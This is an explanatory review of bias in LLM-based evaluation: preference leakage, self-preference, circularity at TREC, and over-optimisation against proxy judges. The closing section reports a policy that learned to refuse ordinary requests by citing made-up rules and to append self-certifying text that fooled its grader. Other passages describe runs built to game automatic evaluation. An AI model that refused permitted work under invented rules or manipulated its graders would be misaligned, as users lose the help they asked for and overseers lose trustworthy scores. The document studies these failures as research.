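2. The team trained one copy of a base model on each teacher's answers, producing three students that differed only in their teacher. It did this with two base models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, choosing versions that had not yet learned from any other chatbot's answers.
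3. Students with the same base model competed in pairs on two sets of questions, Arena-Hard (500 difficult questions) and AlpacaEval 2.0 (805 questions).
4. For each question, a judge read both answers and picked the better one.

Let WR(*i*, *j*) be the win rate that judge *j* gives the student of teacher *i*. The preference leakage score for teachers *i* and *j* compares each student's win rate under its own teacher with its win rate under the other one. In simplified form, it is

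½ × [ (WR(*i*, *i*) − WR(*i*, *j*)) / (WR(*i*, *i*) + WR(*i*, *j*)) + (WR(*j*, *j*) − WR(*j*, *i*)) / (WR(*j*, *j*) + WR(*j*, *i*)) ]

In one AlpacaEval match between Mistral students, GPT-4o gave its own student 55.1% of the wins, while Gemini gave that student only 36.8%. Gemini gave its own student the remaining 63.2%, compared with 44.9% from GPT-4o. The calculation is:

- GPT-4o's student: (55.1 − 36.8) / (55.1 + 36.8) = 0.199
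- Gemini's student: (63.2 − 44.9) / (63.2 + 44.9) = 0.169

The average is 0.184, a score of 18.4%.

When two students are evenly matched and there are no ties, the score equals the gap, in percentage points, between the win rates the two judges give the same student. The same pair of students scored 28.7% on Arena-Hard. If they were evenly matched with no ties, that would mean one judge gives its own student about 64% of the wins and the other judge gives that student about 36%. In lopsided matches, the score is larger than the gap. If one judge gives its own student 90% of the wins and the other judge gives that student 80%, the gap is 10 points but the score is almost 20%.

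### Large scores for some pairs, none for others

Li and colleagues later added Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which made six pairs of judges. The table gives the scores in per cent.

| Judges | Mistral-7B, Arena-Hard | Mistral-7B, AlpacaEval | Qwen-2.5-14B, Arena-Hard | Qwen-2.5-14B, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 28.7 | 18.4 | 37.1 | 18.6 |
| LLaMA-3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 13.1 | 19.8 | 25.4 | 18.4 |
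| Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 | 16.5 | 7.1 | 18.5 | 11.1 |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 | 12.2 | 8.6 | 13.0 | 10.4 |
| GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.3 | −1.5 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| LLaMA-3.3 and Claude 3.5 | −4.4 | −2.6 | 0.0 | 1.7 |

Random mistakes by the judges can't explain the high scores. They pull a win rate toward 50% but not past it, and in the AlpacaEval match above each teacher ranked its own student ahead. Repeating the Mistral experiments three times moved the scores by only about a point. Rewriting the judging prompt had a larger effect, raising the GPT-4o and Gemini score on Arena-Hard from 28.7% to 38.7%.

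Both pairs with scores near zero include LLaMA-3.3, but LLaMA-3.3 being a neutral judge would not be enough to explain the scores. If each judge favoured its own student by a fixed amount, or not at all, a near-zero score would mean that neither judge in the pair favours its student. LLaMA-3.3 scores near zero with both GPT-4o and Claude, so neither of those judges would favour its student, and the two should score about zero together. They score between 8.6% and 13.0%.

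Either the effect depends on the pair, or LLaMA-3.3 slightly underrates its own student. LLaMA-3.3 may resemble both GPT-4o and Claude in style and taste more than those two resemble each other. A bias that two judges share cancels out of the score, so a result near zero doesn't show that either judge is accurate. Li and colleagues suggest that a teacher with a distinctive style gives its students more to imitate, which would fit Gemini's high scores, but they leave measuring this to later work.

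### What makes the effect larger or smaller

To see what drives the effect, the team varied the experiment with the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini. These are the average scores over the two sets of questions:

| Set-up | Average score |
|---|---|
| The judge wrote the training data | 23.6% |
| A student of the judge wrote the data for a new student | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Another model from the teacher's series judged (GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 8.9% |
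| A model from an earlier series in the same family judged (GPT-3.5-turbo, Gemini 1.0 Pro) | 2.8% |
| The student learned from the judge's choices between pairs of answers | 5.2% |
| The student saw four of the judge's answers in its prompt, with no training on them | −2.7% |

The second row shows that the effect can pass through an intermediate model, so a developer could train on affected data without using the judge directly. Models from an earlier series may score low both because they have less in common with the teacher and because they are weaker judges, whose additional random errors would shrink the gap.

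Learning from the judge's choices produced much less leakage than imitating its writing. The students in that experiment learned first from human-written answers, then from the judge's choices through direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely. Reinforcement learning on a judge's scores can change a model much more, so the result doesn't show that training on a judge's verdicts is generally safe.

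The more other data was mixed in with the judge's writing, the lower the score. This held when the judge's writing made up between 10% and 70% of the training data, with no threshold below which the effect vanished. Smaller students tended to score higher, but the trend was weak. Among LLaMA-3 students, the average fell from 26.8% at 1 billion parameters to 23.4% at 8 billion. Among Qwen-2.5 students, it was highest at 3 billion (35.4%) and lower at 0.5 billion (31.1%) and 14 billion (27.9%). Li and colleagues suspect that small models learn mainly the features that recur most often, such as formatting.

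Leakage also varied with the type of question. It was lowest for mathematics questions, which have definite answers, and higher for programming and writing. It was also lower when the judges cited completeness in their explanations than when they cited a more subjective quality such as fairness.

### Which of two disagreeing judges is right

The leakage score can't show which judge is wrong. In the AlpacaEval match, GPT-4o gave its student 55.1% of the wins, and Gemini gave the same student 36.8%. If careful human raters gave that student 55%, nearly all the error would be Gemini's. If they gave it 37%, nearly all would be GPT-4o's, and at 46% the two judges would be equally wrong. The leakage score is 18.4% in every case because it adds the two judges' home-field advantages together. Some of the disagreement may not be error, since two judges can reasonably differ over how much detail an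 answer needs, and each may have taught its student its own preference.

Separating these cases requires human labels. Li and colleagues had three annotators compare the students' answers to 100 AlpacaEval questions. Relative to the annotators' majority votes, Gemini favoured its students most, followed by GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.3. With 100 questions, the margin of error on a win rate is about 10 percentage points, so these results support only a rough ordering.

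*Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) shows how such a split would work, using a larger human dataset. It collected human ratings of 5,364 answers from nine models, then had the same models rate them. Its statistical model predicts a judge's rating from the human rating and the judge's general leniency, with separate terms for the judge's own answers and those of models from the same family. For example, if a judge gives its own answers 0.65 and equally good answers from others 0.40, the bias is 0.25. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated both their own answers and those of models in their family, while Llama 3 8B underrated its own. The same method could measure each teacher's bias toward its student.

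Evidence from public leaderboards is limited. AlpacaEval 2.0 uses a version of GPT-4 as judge, while LMArena ranks models by human votes. Li and colleagues compared the two rankings for three Vicuna models, which they count as students of the GPT series. The Vicuna models ranked an average of 1.33 places higher under GPT-4 than under human voters, and the GPT-4 judge itself ranked 1.00 place higher. Four models are too few to establish a general effect, and the two leaderboards use different questions.

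### How strongly judges prefer their own answers

Research on preference leakage builds on earlier work on self-preference. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 compare summaries of news articles. For each pair of models, the scores they gave their own summaries added up to more than 1, which is the same kind of evidence as a positive leakage score. GPT-4 also identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. When further training changed how well GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 recognised their own writing, their self-preference changed roughly in line with it. This correlation suggests, but does not prove, that models favour their own writing because they recognise it.

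Judges' ability to recognize their students' answers doesn't explain preference leakage well. When Li and colleagues asked the judges to identify those answers, accuracy was between 30% and 53%, no better than guessing. A small text classifier trained for the task told the three teachers' students apart 82.4% of the time. The students' answers therefore carry their teacher's style, which may influence a judge even when it can't identify the source.

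Self-preference can also be justified, because a strong model's answer is often the better one. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) separated justified from unjustified self-preference using questions with answer keys or executable tests. On mathematics problems where exactly one of the two answers being compared was right, Qwen2.5-72B was correct in about 97% of the cases where it chose its own answer. But when its own answer was the wrong one, it still chose it 86% of the time.

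Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that figures like that 86% greatly overstate the bias. A model that answered a question wrongly probably finds it hard, so it may misjudge any wrong answer to that question, whoever wrote it. Their control works as follows:

1. Find a question on which the judge's own answer loses to a better one, according to an answer key or another reference.
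2. Record the probability that the judge votes for its own answer.
3. Replace the judge's answer with a losing answer that another model gave to the same question, and record the probability again.
4. Subtract the second probability from the first. Only the excess counts as self-preference.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own wrong answers with an average probability of 62.0%, compared with 42.7% for other models' wrong answers, an excess of 19.3 points. Llama-3.1-8B voted for its own wrong answers with an average probability of 35.5%, an excess of only 0.3 points. Over 37,448 comparisons, controlling for votes for other models' wrong answers accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half the experiments lost statistical significance.

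Results varied widely around that average. Some judges were harsher on their own wrong answers than on other models', so their reductions exceed 100% and raise the average. Several large models kept a clear bias, including Llama-3.3-70B, with an excess of 23.3 points on MMLU. The control also removes the effect of anything the two wrong answers have in common, including a style that the judge overrates in both. The remaining 10.4% therefore measures bias specifically toward the judge's own answers, and is weak evidence of how much bias there is toward models that write like the judge.

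The same objection applies to the ratio of about 20 that Pombal and colleagues measured for GPT-5 on programming tests, since the tests GPT-5 fails are probably harder than the ones other models fail. They report that self-preference persists after controlling for difficulty, but the ratio may then be lower.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed style from the comparison by having models judge selections instead of generated text, in a task with no right answer. When the judges didn't know who had made a selection, self-preference disappeared, and a small effect in the opposite direction remained. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score and labelling it as another's lowered it, whether or not the label was true. This is consistent with bias arising separately from the style of the text and from what the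 judge is told about its author. Distillation involves bias from style, since evaluators normally hide the authors' names.

### Judges from the same family

Developers sometimes avoid using the teacher as judge and choose another model from the same company instead. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested how much family membership affects verdicts. Judges from four families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) compared answers from every pair of families, in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgements. No judge saw its own answers, but each saw answers from other models in its family.

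Awuni and colleagues measured each judge's bias by comparing its support for its own family's answers with the other judges' average support for the same answers. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% support, compared with 54.4% from the other judges. For Yi, the figures were 49.7% and 42.1%. The advantage was therefore 7.6 points for both families, compared with 8.4 for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama. A simpler measure, how much more often a judge supports its own family than the others, puts Qwen's bias at 16.0 points and Yi's at about zero. That measure mostly tracked quality, because Qwen's answers were the best of the four and Yi's were the worst.

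Human ratings of a subset of the answers did not account for the effect, although the two annotators agreed on only 266 of 400 comparisons. Predictability may explain part of it. On average, judges assigned about twice as much probability to words in related models' answers as to words in other answers. Adding this probability to the statistical model reduced the family effect by 61%. The reduction does not establish a cause, because some other feature could make an answer both more predictable and more highly rated. If predictability raises ratings, a distilled student should benefit even when it belongs to a different family, because it learned from the judge's word choices.

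The effect isn't universal. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) found no consistent family advantage when GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 judged explanations of how neural networks work. GPT-5.4 gave descriptions from its own model an average of 0.48, while Gemini gave them 0.58. On task accuracy, however, the Gemini-based system led the GPT-based one by 0.23 when Gemini judged and by 0.12 when GPT-5.4 judged, which suggests some favouritism. Among models that also read images, *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found that Qwen-based judges tended to favour one another and that LLaVA-1.5 favoured successors built with much of its training process.

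### Reducing the bias

Removing the teacher's style before judging lowers the leakage score. Li and colleagues had another model, Qwen-3-8B, rewrite the students' answers without changing their meaning. For the students of GPT and Gemini, the score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when the rewriting removed style, 9.8% when it removed formatting and 11.2% when it changed the wording. For the students of LLaMA and Gemini, it fell from 18.8% to about 14.5% when the rewriting removed style or formatting, and barely changed when it changed the wording. But rewriting both answers with the same model also makes them more alike, so some of the reduction may come from losing real differences between the students.

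A second test counted GPT-4's choices as errors when they disagreed with human preferences. The bias score was the rate at which GPT-4 wrongly chose the answer associated with GPT-4, minus the rate at which it wrongly chose the other answer. A score of zero would mean no net bias.

| Method | Error bias |
|---|---|
| No correction | 17.8 |
| Warning the judge against self-preference | 18.3 |
| Asking the judge to reason step by step | 15.6 |
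| Paraphrasing | 18.7 |
| Subtracting one overall estimate of the bias | 20.7 |
| Adjusting for the bias found in similar comparisons | 7.3 |

Only the last method made a large difference, and it requires a separate set of comparisons similar to those being judged. Paraphrasing did not help here, even though rewriting had reduced the leakage score, so bringing two judges closer together may not make either more accurate. The descriptions of the data also conflict. The main text says that one answer in each comparison came from a student of GPT-4, but an appendix says the other came from GPT-4 itself. If the appendix is correct, the test measures self-preference more than leakage.

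Step-by-step reasoning has a mixed record elsewhere too. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that it reduced harmful self-preference, but when Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test with their control, the results were inconsistent and some Qwen judges became more biased. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a more structured approach, in which the judge compares answers on one quality at a time, reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average. The study measured self-preference on pairs of answers that two other language models had scored as equally good, so the result depends on those two models scoring fairly.

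Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference was significantly stronger when judges compared two answers directly, as in the leakage experiments, than when they checked answers against a rubric. A majority vote among judges from five families reduced the bias further but did not eliminate it. On HealthBench, where the rubrics are more subjective, self-preference still shifted models' scores by up to 10 points.

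Developers can also exclude models related to the teacher from the judging panel. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026), a study of distilling very small models to extract structured information from articles, used no judges from the teacher's or the student's model family. Its judges came from Google, NVIDIA and Mistral, weren't told which system had written each output, and graded against the original article instead of the teacher's answer. A finding counted only if it held for each judge separately. Excluding related models removes the most direct route for leakage, but judges from different companies can still share a bias, and their agreement would then make an inflated score look more reliable.

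## Search systems that use the language model that grades them

A search system can include its judge as a component, whereas a distilled student only imitates its judge. Grading a document's relevance and deciding how high to rank it are nearly the same task, so a model that does one well can usually do the other. Search researchers have also worked with human relevance labels for decades, and these labels can serve as the independent reference.

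### How people and models grade search results

Much of this research takes place at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of shared evaluations organised by the US standards institute NIST. Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, describe its 2024 retrieval task, which had four steps:

1. Nineteen teams received 301 queries from Bing's search logs and a collection of about 113.5 million passages. They submitted 77 runs. A run is one system's ranked lists of passages for all the queries.
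2. Nobody could read every passage, so the organisers pooled the top 20 passages from each run. For the queries that people judged entirely by hand, the average pool held 332 passages.
3. Assessors graded each pooled passage from 0 (nothing to do with the query) to 3 (devoted to the query and containing at least part of an answer).
4. A formula turned the grades into a score for each run. The main one, nDCG, gives more credit for relevant passages near the top of the list and divides by the score of the best possible list, so a perfect ranking gets 1. Averaging over queries produced a ranking of systems.

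Language models first served as substitutes for the assessors in this process. Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues found in *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) that GPT-3.5 agreed with TREC assessors on 90% of the documents they judged irrelevant, but on only 50% of the relevant ones. Microsoft's Bing began using language models, alongside expert labellers, for most of its offline metrics in late 2022. *Large language models can accurately predict searcher preferences* (2023) reports how Bing's researchers tested prompts on 3,000 older TREC labels. Its figures for one of the prompts work out to about 91% agreement on irrelevant documents and 79% on relevant ones. UMBRELA, an open-source reproduction of Bing's method, supplied the automatic labels at TREC 2024. It prompts GPT-4o with a query, a passage and the definitions of the four grades.

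Developers were also putting language models into the search systems themselves. A typical system finds candidates with a method that needs little compute, such as BM25, and then reranks them with a neural model. BM25 is a formula that compares the words in the query and the document. To turn UMBRELA into a reranker, a developer only has to sort the candidates by the grades it gives them.

### Agreement overall and among the best systems

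Upadhyay and colleagues compared the ranking from UMBRELA's labels with the ranking from human labels, using Kendall's τ (tau). This statistic looks at every pair of systems and asks whether the two rankings put them in the same order. Suppose human labels rank four systems A, B, C, D, and automatic labels rank them B, A, C, D. The rankings agree on five of the six pairs and disagree on one, so

τ = (5 − 1) / 6 ≈ 0.67

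Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and about 0 for unrelated rankings. If there are no ties, the share of pairs that the two rankings order differently is (1 − τ) / 2. At TREC 2024, τ was 0.89, so rankings based on UMBRELA's labels and on manual labels disagreed on about 5.5% of pairs. Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that UMBRELA could replace manual labels when ranking search systems.

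Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, reanalysed the data and disagreed. τ was 0.89 across the 75 systems in their analysis but only 0.51 among the 20 that human labels ranked highest, which means about a quarter of the pairs in that top group were in the wrong order. The assessors ranked UMBRELA's top system fifth, and their own top system came sixth under UMBRELA.

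The overall figure doesn't show this because most pairs are easy to rank. Seventy-five systems form 2,775 pairs. Many of these match a strong system with a weak one, and only 190 are between two systems in the top 20. A judge that ordered the top 20 at random and got every other pair right would still have a τ of about 0.93. Researchers who propose a new system usually need to show that it beats the best existing ones, so those 190 pairs matter most to them.

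A low τ among the top systems doesn't prove that the judge is biased. Strong systems have similar scores, so small errors in either set of labels can reverse their order, and the assessors judged only 27 queries entirely by hand. No second group of assessors labeled the same queries, so nobody knows what τ two groups of people would have reached.

### What happens when systems use the judge

The agreement at TREC 2024 also depended on the fact that few of the systems included an LLM evaluator. In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025), Dietz, Zendel and colleagues warn of circularity, which occurs when an evaluator's output influences the design or training of the system that it later scores. This can happen unintentionally. Even if the system and the evaluator are developed independently, the system may absorb part of the evaluator's method through training data, choice of algorithm or shared rules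 of thumb. In the extreme case, the same procedure both ranks the documents and grades the ranking. Dietz and colleagues compare this to treating BM25's top ten documents as the correct answers, which would give BM25 a perfect score.

The WaterlooClarke team submitted two runs to TREC 2024 that used an LLM to judge passages, and only one of them ranked highly by human labels. For the run uwc1, which the team designed to subvert automatic evaluation, GPT-4o graded a pool of passages from 15 preliminary runs and then compared the best ones in pairs. The run ranked 5th by UMBRELA's labels but 28th by human labels. For uwc2, the team used an LLM relevance prompt to rerank the organisers' baseline run. Reranking improved the baseline's position under both sets of labels, from 7th to 3rd by UMBRELA's and from 9th to 4th by human labels.

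Dietz and colleagues then simulated every team using the judge. They sorted the passages in each run by UMBRELA's official grades, breaking ties with the run's original scores. They computed nDCG for the new runs twice, once with UMBRELA's labels and once with human labels. The table combines their results with additional figures from Clarke and Dietz for the same simulation.

| Systems compared | τ, original runs | τ, runs reranked with UMBRELA |
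|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Top 10 | not given | 0.38 |
| Top 5 | not given | −0.40 |

Reranking improved the systems according to human labels, so developers have a good reason to do it. But it made UMBRELA less accurate at comparing them. Among the top 60 systems, the share of pairs in the wrong order rose from 8% to 18%, and among the top five, UMBRELA reversed seven of the ten pairs. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 with UMBRELA's labels, which suggests almost perfect rankings, but between 0.68 and 0.72 with human labels.

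The simulation is an extreme case because it gave the systems the same labels later used to grade them. A real team would have to generate its own labels, which would match the official ones less exactly. Part of the fall in τ may also come from reranking every run with the same model, which makes the systems more alike and therefore harder to put in order. A comparison with an unrelated reranker of similar quality would separate the two effects, but neither paper reports one. Among the top 20, τ fell by only 0.07, so most of the disagreement there existed before the judge became part of the systems.

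Researchers have also found that LLM judges favour systems that resemble them. In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025) compared LLM rerankers with perfect rankings that they had deliberately degraded, using human labels as the truth. The LLM judges were significantly biased toward the LLM rerankers and had difficulty detecting small differences between systems.

Meng, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges*, came closer to a full cross-evaluation table. They turned eight rerankers from three model families into judges and had each judge score all eight rerankers, plus BM25 alone. Each judge tended to rank its own reranker first and others from its family next. The judge built from RankLLaMA-7B ranked RankLLaMA-7B first and RankLLaMA-13B second, and the judge built from the 13B model reversed that order. When scored with human labels, the two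 rerankers differed by less than 0.01 on each of three test sets.

A reranker is almost certain to come first under its own judge, as with a metric that picks translations, so the scores for other families are more informative. Judges from the two families that don't write out their reasoning (monoT5 and RankLLaMA) rated each other's rerankers well above those of Rank1, a family that does. In some cases they scored Rank1 close to BM25 alone. But under human labels from 2019, BM25 scored 0.248 and the smallest Rank1 model scored 0.402 on a measure of how high relevant documents appear. All three families learned from the same collection of search data, which did not prevent the bias.

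### The case for automatic labels

Cost is the most obvious argument for LLM judges. *Auto-Judge* (Farzi, Hagen and colleagues, 2026) says that a campaign such as TREC easily costs tens of thousands of dollars. At TREC 2024, assessors labelled 27 queries entirely by hand, while the LLM judge UMBRELA labelled all 301.

Automatic labels can also cover documents that no person has judged. Evaluations normally count these documents as irrelevant, which penalises new systems that find them. In the study by Meng and colleagues, human assessors had judged only 71% to 88% of the documents in Rank1's top ten, compared with at least 95% for RankLLaMA-7B. Meng and colleagues think the human labels therefore underestimate Rank1. Human labels are independent of the LLM judge's errors, but they can favour systems similar to those that supplied the documents for judging.

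Upadhyay and colleagues found even higher agreement on longer result lists, with a τ of 0.944 for nDCG over the first 100 passages. They also tested two hybrid methods, one in which UMBRELA removed passages it labeled irrelevant before assessors saw them, and one in which assessors corrected UMBRELA's labels. Neither brought the ranking of systems noticeably closer to the fully manual one. UMBRELA was more lenient than the assessors. It gave a grade of 0 to an average of 108 passages per query, while the assessors gave a 0 to 172. But for a query about cancer rates on "the east coast", an assessor gave the top grade to a document about people of Eastern European Jewish heritage. UMBRELA marked it irrelevant, and Upadhyay and colleagues agreed with UMBRELA.

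Their study came out before Clarke and Dietz's criticism about circularity, so it doesn't answer it. Later defences are mostly pragmatic. Farzi and colleagues observe that many developers prefer a weak, cheap signal to none. Meng and colleagues accept the critics' premise that judging and reranking are the same task, but conclude that researchers should build judges from existing rerankers instead of starting again. In *NormasTCU* (2026), a study of search in Brazilian Portuguese, LLM labels were good enough to compare systems on measures that reward placing relevant documents near the top, but not on measures that only count the relevant documents in the first ten.

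Dietz and colleagues don't reject LLM judges either. They describe a case at the design company Canva, where a language model generated both the test queries and the documents those queries were meant to find. The search system contained no language model, and changes that passed the automatic test were later checked in experiments with real users.

### Guardrails and the tests of them

To reduce circularity, Dietz and colleagues suggest several precautions:

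- Reserve one model or model family for evaluation, and keep it out of the systems under test.
- Let several models vote, leaving out any that are related to the system.
- Keep the judge's identity and prompt secret, and change them from time to time.
- Keep people involved, and plant wrong labels among the model's to check that assessors aren't simply approving whatever they see.

Another safeguard is to base the grading on information that people wrote and kept secret. Evaluations of systems that write reports from search results often use "nuggets", questions and answers that a good report should cover. *Insider Knowledge* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens if a system obtains the secret nuggets. For 19 report requests, assessors had written nuggets without help from a language model. The team built a system called Crucible, which generates its own nuggets and writes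 a report around them. Replacing Crucible's nuggets with the assessors' raised the share of the assessors' nuggets that its reports covered by 44% to 59%. When Crucible also used the judge's prompts to discard sentences that would fail, it scored between 0.97 and 0.99 on all four measures.

That test assumes a complete leak, but Crucible sometimes guessed an assessor's nugget unaided, such as how much a court had ordered Bayer to pay one plaintiff. Early results from TREC 2025 suggest that knowing the prompts can be enough to distort a score. In one track, filtering citations with the judge's prompt raised the automatic score for citation support from 0.83 to 0.99, and the team's approaches all scored between 0.97 and 0.99. In another track, human annotators scored the team's approaches from 0.59 to 0.80. The two tracks had different tasks, so the gap between them doesn't measure home-field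 advantage, but the automatic scores in the first track were too close together to tell the approaches apart.

*DoGMaTiQ* (2026) provides a test of grading with a different model family. Li, Liu and colleagues used automatically generated nuggets to rank 59 systems from a 2025 TREC track, ten of which used Crucible with a Llama model. The ranking agreed with the one from human-written nuggets at τ = 0.734 when Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated the nuggets, but at only 0.319 when Llama did. With the Llama nuggets, the ten Crucible systems also stood out with inflated scores.

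This fits circularity, but Claude may also have written better nuggets, since the Llama nuggets were well formed but less tailored to the person requesting the report. Software decided which nuggets each report covered in both of these rankings and in the human-nugget ranking they were compared with. When people made those decisions for the reference ranking, τ was 0.505 for both models. Claude kept an advantage only on a version of τ that gives more weight to the top systems, 0.383 to 0.287. Recalculating τ without the ten Crucible systems would be a more direct test, but the paper doesn't report it. *DoGMaTiQ* also predicts that running Crucible with Claude would inflate scores under Claude's nuggets, so writing the nuggets with a different model family helps only as long as the search systems don't use that family too.

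In *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, Dietz generalises this point. Developers can also build panels of models, varied prompts and predicted labels into their systems, and have good reason to, because a judge inside a system often improves it. A judge that agreed with people about last year's systems may therefore be unreliable for this year's. Dietz proposes collecting new human judgments on current systems in every evaluation cycle.

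TREC has begun testing the LLM judges themselves. Its 2026 *Call for Participation* includes a new track, AutoJudge, which collects runs from other tracks before anyone has assessed them and asks participants to label them with candidate LLM judges. Once people have assessed the runs, the track ranks the judges by how well they agree with the human assessments. A pilot by TREC Auto-Judge used anonymised runs from four 2025 tracks. The organisers delay publishing the human results so that new models can't memorise them. The measures described by Farzi and colleagues include versions that focus on the top systems.

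## Policies trained by small judges and checked by a larger one

Search researchers could check LLM judges against human labels, but a chatbot in training keeps producing new kinds of answers that nobody has labelled, and paying people to grade every stage of a training run is expensive. Researchers therefore often treat one large model's scores as the truth. They train smaller judges to reproduce its scores, train policies against the small judges, and have the large model grade the policies. They usually call the large model the gold judge, or the gold reward model if it is a reward model.

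This design makes home-field advantage easy to calculate because the gold judge stands in for an independent reference. The result is only as accurate as the gold judge's verdicts on the text the policy has learned to write.

### Over-optimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) at OpenAI used this design in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* to measure how far a policy can be optimized before it gets worse. Their gold reward model, which had 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. Smaller reward models, called proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from those labels.

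The team then optimised against each proxy by reinforcement learning and by best-of-*n* sampling, which keeps whichever of *n* answers the proxy scores highest. With both methods, the proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

To compare runs, the team measured how far the optimised policy had moved from the starting policy. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each answer the new policy writes, take the logarithm of the answer's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, then average over answers. The result is 0 if the policies are identical. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gain in gold score, *R*:

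- Best-of-*n*: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)
- Reinforcement learning: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*)

The coefficient α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how fast the improvement shrinks and turns into a loss. Each method has its own α and β. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = α/2β, with a gain of α²/4β, and returns to the starting quality at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to the starting quality at about 2.7 times that distance. It falls more gently because log *d* grows more slowly than *d*.

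For best-of-*n*, the KL divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gain peaks at 1.0 when the proxy picks from about 150 answers, and drops to 0.95 with 1,000 answers and 0.66 with 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

Gao and colleagues link the two coefficients to different kinds of error. One is random noise in the proxy's scores. When quality and noise vary equally, half of the proxy's apparent gain is real. This kind of error makes α smaller than the slope of the proxy's own score, but it can't make the gold score fall. The gold score falls only if the policy reaches kinds of answers that the proxy did not learn to judge. For example, a proxy trained on data in which longer answers were better may reward answers that are far too long. Gao and colleagues think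 β mostly reflects this second kind of error, and they found that β was smaller for larger proxies.

Penalizing the policy for drifting from its starting point did not improve the gold score at any given distance from that point. The penalty worked like stopping the training early.

Later studies extended the curves. Direct preference optimisation and similar methods use no separate reward model, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula fits them too, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of data. With *M* comparisons to train the proxy and a limit of *K* on the KL divergence, the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

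√min(log *M*, *K*)

In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation. It implies that a developer should increase the policy's drift only in proportion to log *M*. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log *M*, which roughly doubles the useful drift but raises the achievable gain by only about 41%.

Gao and colleagues warned that their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model actively, and that their curves might fail for policies that could.

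### Judges that score without reasoning

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, by a team from Meta and Yale, repeated the design with LLM judges:

1. The gold judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, scored answers to a wide range of prompts from 0 to 9. This produced about 164,000 training examples.
2. Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters learned to reproduce the scores. Some learned to give a score directly. Others, the reasoning judges, learned to imitate the reasoning that gpt-oss-120b had written before each score, and then practised matching its scores through reinforcement learning.
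3. Three policies (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) trained for up to 1,200 steps against these judges.
4. The training judge and gpt-oss-120b both graded the policies on 1,000 held-out prompts.

With judges that gave a score directly, the results resembled those of Gao and colleagues. Most policies eventually received the maximum score of 9 from their training judge, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell far below their earlier peak. A larger judge raised the peak and delayed the fall, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent it. The team also tried four strengths of KL penalty with that judge and the Llama policy, and the score from gpt-oss-120b fell every time.

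### The gold judge's score rises too

The reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters seemed to solve the problem. Policies trained against them approached the top score from their training judge. Their scores from gpt-oss-120b also rose, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Going by the scores alone, nearly all of the gain was real and the home-field advantage was close to zero.

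The team then inspected 100 examples, in which the Llama policy consistently refused ordinary requests by citing rules it had made up, then added text endorsing the refusal, written as if the answer had already ended. In one case, a user had asked for a short essay on good habits. In its reasoning, gpt-oss-120b treated the invented rule as real, and the refusal received a 9.

Models are known to exploit LLM judges by vouching for their own answers. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists "self-certification" among LLM judges' biases, along with biases toward long answers and flattery. The Meta and Yale team had seen similar tricks in early experiments, so the grading prompt already told the judge to check for manipulation and penalize it. The team rewrote the prompt several times to target this trick, but gpt-oss-120b still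 missed it.

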